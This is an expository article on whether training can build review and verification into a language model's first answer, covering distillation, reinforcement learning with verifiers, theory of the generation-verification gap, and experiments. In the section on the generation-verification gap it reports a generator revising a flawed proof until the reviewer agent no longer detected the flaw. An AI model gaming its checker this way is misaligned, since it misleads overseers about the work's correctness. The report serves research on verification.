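# Training AI models to produce reviewed-quality output directly, and whether separate checking can then be dropped

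## What a review pass does, and what it would mean to train it into the model

Large language models often make mistakes in their first drafts of text, computer code and mathematical proofs. A common remedy is a review pass, a separate step in which a model, a program or a person judges the draft and may send it back for revision. The model that writes the draft is the *generator*, and whatever judges it is the *verifier*. Review passes raise quality, but they make every task slower and more expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to train generators whose first answer is already as good as reviewed work. Whether this training succeeds and whether it makes separate review unnecessary are different questions, and the second is harder. Developers need reliable judgements of which outputs are good both to train the model and to show that the training worked, but such judgements are scarce.

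### One proof and its reviewers

In October 2026, work on a problem in number theory went through nearly every kind of review relevant here. The Manin constant is a whole number that number theorists attach to certain elliptic curves (curves with cubic equations), and Yuri Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved the conjecture in *On The Manin Constant* with heavy use of AI, and published an account of how they did it. Nie, who had never studied number theory, gave the problem to ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 and got back a purported solution. When the three read it, they found that it proved a weaker result, which left many values open. Chi kept prompting, at one point steering the model away from local geometry and towards global properties of the curve. This led to a proof that the constant is at most 2, and eventually to a proof of the whole conjecture.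 Nie, knowing only that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed, then started a fresh session and got a cleaner argument.

Chi then ran 12 independent checks of the cleaner draft, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and all 12 passed it. Liu tried OSVerify, a verification program in which one AI agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is real. OSVerify found a false claim that affected three places in the argument, and suggested a repair. A second run on a stronger model found nothing more. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes OSVerify, human readers had also missed the mistake.

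The run that found the mistake used GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the 12 checks. So raw ability probably doesn't explain why this run found the mistake, but the checking procedure might. This is a single case, though, and Liu is one of OSVerify's developers.

A reviewer's objection can also be more useful than its verdict. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which reviewer agents must approve a report before the system can mark it finished. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave it an open problem in group theory. It returned a proof but marked it as incorrect, because a reviewer agent had found a gap. Lackenby read the criticism, realised he knew how to fill the gap, and told the system, which then wrote up a complete proof. He generalised the result and sent it back for a last review, which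 found two more minor slips.

Case studies tend to feature memorable catches, so averages are useful too. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that pairs of programs were equivalent. Across 1,000 pairings of a model with a task, 56.4% of first responses were correct, rising to 79.7% when the models could revise using a verifier's error reports. The models were best at repairing proofs that had the right form and conclusion but a bad step in between, fixing 125 of 159. Zheng and colleagues report a larger gain on a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 19% for the underlying model alone to 48% for the whole system, but the system also had its own tools and no limit on computation, so the gain can't all be attributed to review.

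### Two uses for the record

An episode like the Manin proof leaves a record of a draft, an objection and a corrected draft. One option is to run the loop again on the next problem without learning from that record. Rethlas, a system described in Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), works this way. Its generator keeps its working history from round to round, including failed attempts. Its verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the draft and the references, so the reasoning behind the draft cannot affect its assessment. The loop stops when the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps. Rethlas later reproduced essentially the same Manin proof, using OSVerify as the verifier and starting from only the statement of the conjecture.

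The other option is to train on the record, so that the generator's first draft on a new problem already looks like a corrected one. The training has to teach the generator to avoid mistakes like the one in the Manin proof when working on unfamiliar problems. Memorising the corrected proof would be of little use, since nobody needs it written again.

The source of the verdicts in the training data also matters. Of the 13 AI verdicts on the flawed draft, 12 were wrong. Training the model on those 12 as quality labels (recorded judgements that an output is good or bad) would have taught it to repeat the error.

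### What "dropping the check" can mean

The mildest version removes the second prompt that asks the same model to review its answer. This loses little independent judgement, because the model that wrote the draft would also have judged it. Liu holds that this kind of self-checking reduces errors only slightly.

Removing a check by a different model or a tool is a bigger step, because these external checks can bring in facts that the generator did not have when it wrote. A test suite runs the code and checks the results. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows.

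Removing the human has different consequences. In the Manin case, people noticed that the first "solution" answered a weaker question than the one Nie had asked. A verifier that looks only for invalid steps could have passed that proof, because every step can be valid in a proof of the wrong theorem. The authors also take responsibility for the paper's correctness, and a more accurate model would not replace that.

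Evidence about one of these removals does not necessarily apply to the others, because a model may gain nothing from a second prompt but still gain a good deal from running its tests.

It can also be unclear whether the generator has learned to work without checking or now does the checking itself. Current models typically write out their reasoning before they answer, and part of it can be checking: trying a small case, running into a contradiction, going back. Users can often control how long this lasts with a setting called reasoning effort. Suppose a model used to spend 2,000 words on a draft and a reviewer spent 3,000 on reading it, and after training the model spends 5,000 words by itself and gets the same result. Training has removed the separate review pass without reducing the total computation. First-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks that a single sample gets right with no later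 check, does not distinguish this model from one that has learned to work without checking. Telling them apart requires a comparison at equal computation.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model on reviewed work. The developer supplies a prompt and a response, and the model learns to predict the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train in the effects of a review, the developer uses the revised draft as the response.

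Distillation trains a *student* model to produce directly what a slower or better-informed *teacher* produces. Here the teacher can be the same model plus its review pass. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone. It may also learn from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains. If the teacher gives token *a* the probability q(a) and the student gives it π(a), training minimises −Σ q(a) log π(a), which is smallest when the two lists agree. The full list helps because it also shows which alternatives were nearly as good.

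Both methods train the student on text that someone else wrote, but in use it must continue from its own. After an early error, it is working from a kind of text that its training never covered. If ε is the error rate on the teacher's text and T is the length of the output, the worst-case total error can grow like εT², so the problem is worst for long outputs. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write first. The teacher then supplies next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text, including the points after an error, which a reference solution would never contain.

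The teacher can be a larger model or a copy of the student given privileged information, meaning information available in training but not in use, such as a reference solution or a critique. The second option suits review well, because a copy given the reviewer's objection can teach a copy without it. Song and Zheng caution that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student's text has gone wrong.

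Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without a teacher. The model makes attempts, a program checks each one against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The check is exact and takes little compute, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that it works only where a verifiable right answer exists.

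A legal memo or an essay has no such answer, so developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual formula. The reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is r(x, y) = Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is its weight. If accuracy has weight 0.7 and clarity 0.3, an accurate but muddled answer earns 0.7. Another language model, the verifier, usually does the scoring, and according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes the method depend strongly on the verifier's quality. A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the training data, then declined in the fourth and fifth.

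RLVR and rubric training therefore still need a verifier. They use it during training, which is done once, in the hope that the deployed model won't need it.

### AlphaGo Zero and the fixed point

The clearest demonstration that a network can absorb the results of a slower process is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from its rules alone (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works. For each position, a neural network outputs *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses *p* and *v* to explore how the game might continue. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move and counts how often it visits each possible move. Those counts yield a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than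 *p*.

Training pulls the network towards the search. It minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result of the game and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is the same expression as in distillation, with the search as the teacher. A better network then guides a better search, which sets a better target, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives two candidate moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the search returns 80% and 20%. Training shifts the network towards 80/20. The next search, starting from there, might return 85/15. If the search eventually returns the same probabilities it started from in every position, the process has reached a *fixed point*. The network has nothing more to learn from this search, and running the search no longer changes its choice of moves. In the case of review, a developer could remove the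 check at a fixed point and lose nothing. But a fixed point guarantees only that the network matches this particular search, and a deeper search might still return different probabilities.

AlphaGo Zero did not reach that point. After 40 days of training, the raw network, playing its most probable move without search, had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four, so with a gap of 2,130 the raw network would almost never win. Training had still brought the raw network close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that had beaten the European champion using a full search on 176 graphics processors. Some of the gap between the raw network and the version with search may come from the longer searches in the test, which allowed five seconds a move, whereas searches in the first training run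 took about 0.4 seconds.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a general recipe in this. In a post dated October 19, 2017, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed replacing the tree search with any procedure that calls a model many times to reach a better judgement, for instance by splitting a question into parts or by thinking about it for longer. The model then learns to bypass the expensive procedure. In the fuller scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, a human H directs the procedure with copies of the model A as assistants, and training repeats the step

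A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. No person can judge the whole job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, then delegate each part. Christiano's motive was safety more than cost. A reward that captures what people care about is hard to write down, and the formal paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), uses no external reward.

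The analogy with Go is also weakest here. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and that result corrects the network even when the search was poor. Human deliberation has no final score, so an error in the amplified judgement can pass straight into the next model. OpenAI's early experiments did not test this. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with an algorithm standing in for the human. The method did about as well as ordinary supervised training on the right answers.

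### Three answers

Some researchers expect that training can teach a model to produce the reviewed result directly. If review only rearranges what the model already knows, the model can in principle learn to predict the result. The residual gain, meaning the improvement a separate check still brings after such training, should then shrink towards zero. The history of AI tools offers some support for this. Liu observes that parts of a system that make up for a model's weaknesses become unnecessary as models improve. When Liu's group rebuilt its proving system for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the verifier but removed the stronger outside model that the previous version had consulted every hour or two.

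On a second view, the model does the review as part of its own reasoning. Some checks, such as redoing a calculation, have to be worked through step by step, and training cannot replace those steps with an instant guess. But the model can carry them out before it answers, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its own proofs. This removes the separate review call but still requires most of the computation.

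Others hold that an independent check must stay, because a model that missed an error while writing is likely to miss it again on rereading. Liu compares this check to journal refereeing, where the referee has no stake in the proof being true. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026), a mathematics paper whose proof came out of long sessions with Codex, sets a stricter standard. It treats agreement among AI agents only as a reason to check further, and presents its result as preliminary even after two outside AI-assisted audits, because no human had yet done a full independent audit.

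How much can be gained on any of these views depends on what theorists call the generation-verification gap, the improvement available from filtering a model's outputs by a verifier's judgement. A separate verifier can also miss flaws. Zheng and colleagues found that a generator that cannot repair a flawed argument will occasionally keep revising it until the reviewer agent can no longer detect the flaw, even though it is still there. They call this rare, but it happened through revision alone, and training a generator on a reviewer's approval would apply the same pressure over many thousands of drafts.

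## What theory says about learning from a checker

A generator can learn from a verifier only to the extent that the verifier can tell the generator's good outputs from its bad ones. Theorists have defined a measure of how much there is to learn this way. They have also identified checks that no amount of training can build into a short first answer.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a common method of self-improvement. A model *f* writes many answers to each question, a verifier *g* scores them, and the model trains on the high-scoring answers. The verifier is often the same model with a different prompt.

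Let J(f) be the average quality of the model's answers, which is simply accuracy if every answer is right or wrong. Filtering gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a new probability, proportional to f(y | x) · w(y), where the weight w(y) depends on the verifier's score. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *w* is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. If f[w] stands for the model's answers after filtering, the generation-verification gap is

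gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The model writes five answers, and three of them give the correct $10. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

The model is then trained to make its ordinary answers as accurate as the filtered ones. If its new accuracy is within ε of the filtered accuracy, the improvement lies between gap − ε and gap + ε. When the gap is zero, the filtered answers are no more accurate than the model's original ones, so any change in accuracy comes from imperfect copying. When the gap is negative, faithful training on the filtered answers makes the model less accurate.

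The gap can vanish because the model always gives the same answer, leaving the verifier nothing to choose between, or because the verifier's scores no longer track quality. In tests on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training, at about the same rate for every size. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but Song and colleagues attribute the excess to better formatting of the answers. The models' answers also became less varied. The chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts at a question fell, possibly because the verifier had rejected rare but correct answers.

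Some models have no gap, even on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. When Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering by its own judgement added 17 points. For the three smaller models, the gap was about zero. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold in puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model could teach itself to improve on puzzles with two or three characters, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without correct answers from outside.

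### Sharpening

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) expresses the difficulty with the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let P be the model after some round of self-training, P′ the model after the next round, and X the ability it is supposed to acquire. Then

I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The training data came from the model, so they can't contain anything about X that the model did not. Outside data or a check against the true answer would escape this limit.

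Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the improvement is computational, because a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Finding the model's most probable response can be intractable because there are astronomically many possible responses, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. The model can therefore recognise a good response that it would rarely produce.

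*Sharpening* is training that shifts a model towards the responses it already rates highest. In the simplest version, the developer samples N responses to each question from the model, keeps the one the model rates highest, and trains the model on the kept responses. This *amortises* the search, meaning that the developer does it once, in training, rather than for every new question. The theory uses the model's own probability for the whole response as the rating, though a model's verdict on its own answer would also fit the framework.

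Huang and colleagues tried this with N = 50. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems than the original model's usual answer. On easier school problems, the improvement was only 2%. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement, but they show that training can give a single answer some of the accuracy that previously required a search over 50 answers.

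The method works only if the good response appears among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model produces its top-rated response. If *p* is one in 20 for every question, the coefficient is 20. In the worst case, any method of this type needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that actively explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this limit, but only if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

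Sharpening also helps only if the model tends to rate correct responses above incorrect ones. If it confidently prefers a wrong answer, sharpening would make it give that answer more often. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, choosing the most probable of many responses favoured short ones that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy went down.

### What one verifier leaves behind

The same reasoning applies to training with an outside verifier. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts on average 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or about 82%, are right.

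Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the original accuracy, β the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and α its false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then accuracy after filtering is

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

Filtering multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by β/α. Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and β/α is 3, so they rise to 4.5, which is the same 82%.

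Now suppose that training works perfectly, and the model's first answers are 82% right with no filtering. Running the same verifier again would help less than before, because training has mostly removed the errors it could catch, and it misses many of those that remain. Suppose it now accepts 80% of wrong answers, up from 30%, and still accepts 90% of right ones. Filtering again then raises accuracy only to about 84%. A different verifier that misses different kinds of errors might still accept only 30% of the remaining wrong answers. If it also accepted 90% of right ones, it would raise accuracy to about 93%.

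| Filtering | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier, before training | 90% | 30% | 60% | 81.8% |
| First verifier, after training | 90% | 80% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| Different verifier, after training | 90% | 30% | 81.8% | 93.1% |

So the residual gain is 1.7 points with the verifier used in training and 11.3 points with the other one. Training removes the errors its verifier can detect and leaves the rest. A developer who tested only the first verifier might conclude that review had become unnecessary, when a different reviewer could still remove most of the remaining errors. Filtering with the first verifier could even lower accuracy, to about 80% if it accepted every remaining error while still rejecting a tenth of the right answers.

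The 80% is an assumption, and real verifiers may lose more or less of their power. The result for the different verifier also assumes that its errors are independent of the first one's. Aksu shows that each independent check multiplies the odds, so a third check as good as the first would raise accuracy from 93% to nearly 98%. Checks that share a weakness help much less. Twelve AI checks passed the flawed draft of the Manin proof. If each had an independent 30% chance of passing it, all twelve would do so about once in two million cases. The mistake was far more likely to be one that nearly all of them were prone to miss. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found larger gains when the verifier came from a different model family.

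The example also assumes that the model has the same 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose instead that it always gets 60% of the questions right and always gets the other 40% wrong. The verifier could still reject many of the wrong answers, but the model would never produce right ones to replace them. Retrying until the verifier accepted an answer would leave accuracy at 60%. Training on the accepted answers would too, unless what the model learned from the easy questions carried over to the hard ones.

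### Scored attempts and good examples

Developers could also train the model without a verifier, by having it imitate good solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that imitation can be much worse than training with a verifier for the same amount of data and computation.

They compare two kinds of training. In *verifier-free* training, the model receives *n* correct solutions from an expert and copies them. In *verifier-based* training, it writes *n* solutions itself and receives a score for each, but never sees the expert's work. In both cases, answers are limited to H tokens. Each token scores 0 until the model reaches the right solution and 1 after that, so the model scores higher if it gets there sooner. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a model that reaches the solution at token 400 scores about 600.

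The theorem has three main conditions:

- *Heterogeneity*: the base model's solutions to the same problem must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer.
- *Anti-concentration*: the base model must have a reasonable chance of writing a solution that scores well above its own average.
- *Enough data*: *n* must grow at least in proportion to H.

Under these conditions, verifier-free training falls short of the best expert that is not too different from the base model by at least order H/√n in the worst case. Verifier-based training falls short by at most order H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these bounds are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If H and n grow together, the difference grows like √H.

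The reason is that an imitator has to copy a mixture of quick and slow solutions without the scores that would show which are better. If the solutions hardly vary, imitation can do well. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that imitation loses for every model. Setlur and colleagues did find that the models they tested met the first two conditions. They also trained GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on an artificial task in which a response is correct once it contains a hidden sequence of five tokens. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation of correct responses, and its lead widened with more data and longer responses.

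This result supports using a verifier in training, provided that the scores are accurate, but it leaves open whether the model needs one after deployment. Setlur and colleagues count reinforcement learning as verifier-based, even if the trained model later answers with no check. They also count running a verifier over many samples at the time of use, and they say that they do not study the difference between the two. The algorithm in their proof fits a verifier to the scored solutions and then tunes the generator against it, and its end product is a generator.

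The label "verifier-free" is also misleading. It covers sampling a model's solutions and training only on the correct ones, even though something had to check which were correct. The method that Song and colleagues analyse is an example when its verifier only accepts or rejects answers. Under the theorem's conditions, a developer who discards the rejected answers and the scores loses useful information.

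### Checks that need more steps than the answer has room for

Even a perfect verifier with unlimited training data can't teach a model to do every check if the model has to answer immediately. Current language models are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so they can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there.

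In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out what a transformer can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any procedure can reach with a fixed number of passes through such a network. Their main test is to combine a long list of elements of A₅, a group of 60 elements that behave like the rotations of a 20-sided die. The model has to name the die's final position. The order of the rotations matters, and there is no known shortcut.

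On long lists, no training method can make a model that compresses its reasoning into a few tokens do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. The proof depends on a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits, though the experiments agree with it. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 elements. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

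This limits what sharpening can do, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Training may be able to replace fifty independent attempts at a question with one, because the attempts run in parallel, but it can't do the same for a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

The model has to write such a calculation out in its chain of thought. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a chain of T steps is enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove, without relying on an open conjecture, that longer chains always make more problems solvable. For any reasonable limit r(n) on the number of steps, where *n* is the length of the input and r(n) is at least *n*, and for every ε > 0, some problems are solvable in about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in any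 fixed multiple of r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n*. So no fixed allowance of reasoning is enough for every possible check, although nobody knows whether practical checks, such as reviewing a legal memo, are among the hard ones.

Results of this kind describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they may reveal little about inputs of ordinary size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that one such bound applies only to inputs far longer than any real system could process. More direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who removed the chains of thought of four open models on competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. However, these models had learned to reason in writing, and a model trained to answer directly might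 do better.

The same theory helps show which reviews are easy. If a draft contains every step, a verifier can check all the steps at once, each against the one before. If the draft gives only a conclusion, He and colleagues argue that a verifier able to judge it in a single pass could also solve the problem in a single pass. This is true when there are few possible answers, such as the 60 in their task, because the verifier could test them all in parallel. It isn't true for a large Sudoku, where a completed grid is quick to check but there are far too many grids to try.

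### Facts the model does not have

A reviewer may also know something that the generator doesn't. Two papers on distillation calculate what this costs when the teacher has privileged information. Call that information R, and let Z be what the student can see, namely the prompt and the text so far. As *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) both show, the best the student can do is to average the teacher's predictions over everything that R might have been. The training loss can't fall below

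I(A; R | Z),

which is how much R reveals about the teacher's next token A beyond what Z already reveals.

Suppose a reviewer looks up a contract and corrects the model's date for it to 2019. The correction does not help the model date the next contract. If ten years are equally plausible from the prompt, the best possible model gives each a probability of 10%, and its loss stays at log 10 however long training lasts. The model can learn to leave the date blank or ask for the contract, if the reviewer ever does so.

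*Overcoming Scaling Limits* also measures how much a teacher can depend on such information. The experiment started from incorrect partial solutions written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A copy of the model given the reference solution recovered and reached a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the model alone and 32% for a copy given an unrelated reference. So the advantage came from the content of the reference, which the student will not have when it is deployed. According to *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the leftover loss can also distort training. This problem does not arise with an outside teacher that sees only what the student sees.

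Mathematics is a special case because the solution follows from the problem, so a student without the reference solution lacks computation or skill rather than facts. Even then, a teacher with privileged information may fail to pass on its ability. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a simple game in which the student writes a string of zeros and ones and wins if all the digits are the same. At first the student chooses each digit at random, so with ten digits it wins once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher can see the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. Following this advice would always win, but the student can't see the last digit in advance, so each recommendation looks like a coin toss to it and training changes nothing. The student could have won without the teacher's information by repeating its own first digit. Reinforcement learning might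 have found that strategy by rewarding the rare wins.

For factual questions, whether checking helps depends on how well the model has learned the fact. Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on a set of trivia questions, and concluded that a model which doesn't know an answer can't recognise it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) refined this by teaching eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and testing them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, but with more training, production caught up with recognition in most of them. So checking can help with a half-learned fact, and further training can make it unnecessary. Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. They could neither produce nor recognise thinly documented ones, such as old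 lottery numbers, so a reviewer would have to look them up.

Facts that change are harder still. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as correct. Such a model can't be relied on to catch an outdated answer by checking its own work, so the check needs a source that has the current fact.

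## Experiments that train critique and revision into the first answer

In these experiments, a model or a program judges drafts during training, the developer trains on the result, and the finished model answers without review. This usually improves the first answer. Fewer papers test whether the first answer becomes as good as a reviewed one, and only one of the papers below measures how much review still improves the answer after training.

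### From revised drafts to first drafts

In an early experiment of this kind, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without human labels of which answers were harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its response, and prompted it again to rewrite the response. The rewritten version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

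Bai and colleagues had a model critique and revise its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, guided each time by one of 16 written principles picked at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The training examples left out the drafts and critiques, so the fine-tuned model learned to give the revised response straight away. The only signal of harmlessness came from how the critiquing model applied the principles.

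Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than one trained by reinforcement learning on human labels. It was less helpful than either. A further stage of reinforcement learning, with an AI choosing the less harmful of two responses, made the model more harmless than both. A scoring model trained on human judgements rated each successive revision as more harmless. However, the paper doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model's answers matched those from the revision loop, because the crowdworkers compared trained models only with one another.

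The critiques may not have mattered much. In large models, revisions scored about as well without a critique as with one. Bai and colleagues read their largest model's critiques and found many inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally improvements.

Two years later, researchers at Meta tested the idea on a wider range of procedures and compared the trained model directly with each of them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, took their title from psychology, where System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and System 1 is fast and automatic. They applied four multi-step procedures to Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta:

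- *Rephrase and Respond*: the model restates the question in more detail, then answers the restated version.
- *System 2 Attention*: the model rewrites the prompt to remove bias and irrelevant material, then answers.
- *Branch-Solve-Merge*: to judge which of two answers is better, the model lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately, and averages the scores.
- *Chain of thought*: the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

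None of these procedures involves reviewing a finished draft, but the experiment also tests whether a direct answer can replace a longer procedure.

Yu and colleagues had no known correct answers to train on, so they filtered the model's answers for consistency. For Rephrase and Respond, they ran the procedure eight times on each question and kept the majority answer, discarding questions with no majority. For Branch-Solve-Merge, they judged each pair of answers in both orders and kept the pair only if the same answer won both times. They then trained the model on the final answers without the intermediate steps.

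| Procedure and task | Direct answer | Full procedure | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, questions containing a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
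| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

In three of the five rows, the trained model beat the procedure it had learned from. One reason is that it learned from filtered results, which are more reliable than a single run. Without the filter, the score on the last-letter task was 87.5% instead of 98%. Practice on a narrow task also helped. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way but without rephrasing, raised the last-letter score from 30% to 69.5%. The distilled judge used four tokens per judgement, compared with about 2,100 for Branch-Solve-Merge.

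Training a student model on chain-of-thought answers failed in mathematics. The training set had 7,461 questions, each paired with the majority answer from ten chains of thought, and 56.8% of those answers were right. Wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main problem, because a student that had learned to produce answers of the same quality would have scored about 57%. Taking a majority vote over ten of the student's answers didn't help, and scored 7.35%.

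Yu and colleagues note that mathematics requires different reasoning from their other tasks, but they did not test the cause. The limits on sequential computation described in the previous section are a plausible explanation. A word problem can need several calculations that each use the previous result, whereas the coin task only requires working out whether the number of flips is odd or even. Yu and colleagues also mention another method that removes the written steps gradually during training. It does much better than removing them all at once, but still does worse than written reasoning.

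### Critiques that the model sees only in training

Later methods make more use of the critique itself. In Critique Fine-Tuning, introduced in 2025, the student receives a question and a draft answer and learns to write the critique. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, instead give the student the critique and train it to write the corrected answer. Their method has four steps:

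1. The student writes a draft *y′* in answer to a question *x*.
2. A larger teacher model writes a critique *c* of that draft.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer *ŷ*, having seen the question, draft and critique.
4. The student learns to produce the refined answer from the same three inputs, by minimising −log S(ŷ | x, y′, c), where S is the probability that the student gives to the refined answer.

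In use, the student receives only *x*. It isn't obvious that this should work, because the student was trained to correct a draft using a critique and must now answer without either. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that the training makes the model more sensitive to the features of a problem that lead to errors, but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student, a 70-billion-parameter one as the teacher, and 100,000 training questions. The method doesn't check the teacher's refined answers against known results, so the quality signal is the teacher's judgement. On five mathematics tests, the student's average score rose from 41.3% to 46.9%. Critique Fine-Tuning with the same teacher reached 41.5%, and ordinary distillation, in which the teacher answers the question without seeing the student's draft, reached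 43.7%.

Critique-Guided Distillation beats ordinary distillation by 3.2 points, a comparison that isolates the value of reviewing the student's own draft. Two of those points come from a single test, AMC23, where the difference is four questions out of 40. Its advantage is clearer in preserving other abilities. Training a model to write critiques can shift it away from writing answers, and a version of Critique Fine-Tuning that used critiques from GPT-4o lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 55.6%. Critique-Guided Distillation left the score at 76.1%.

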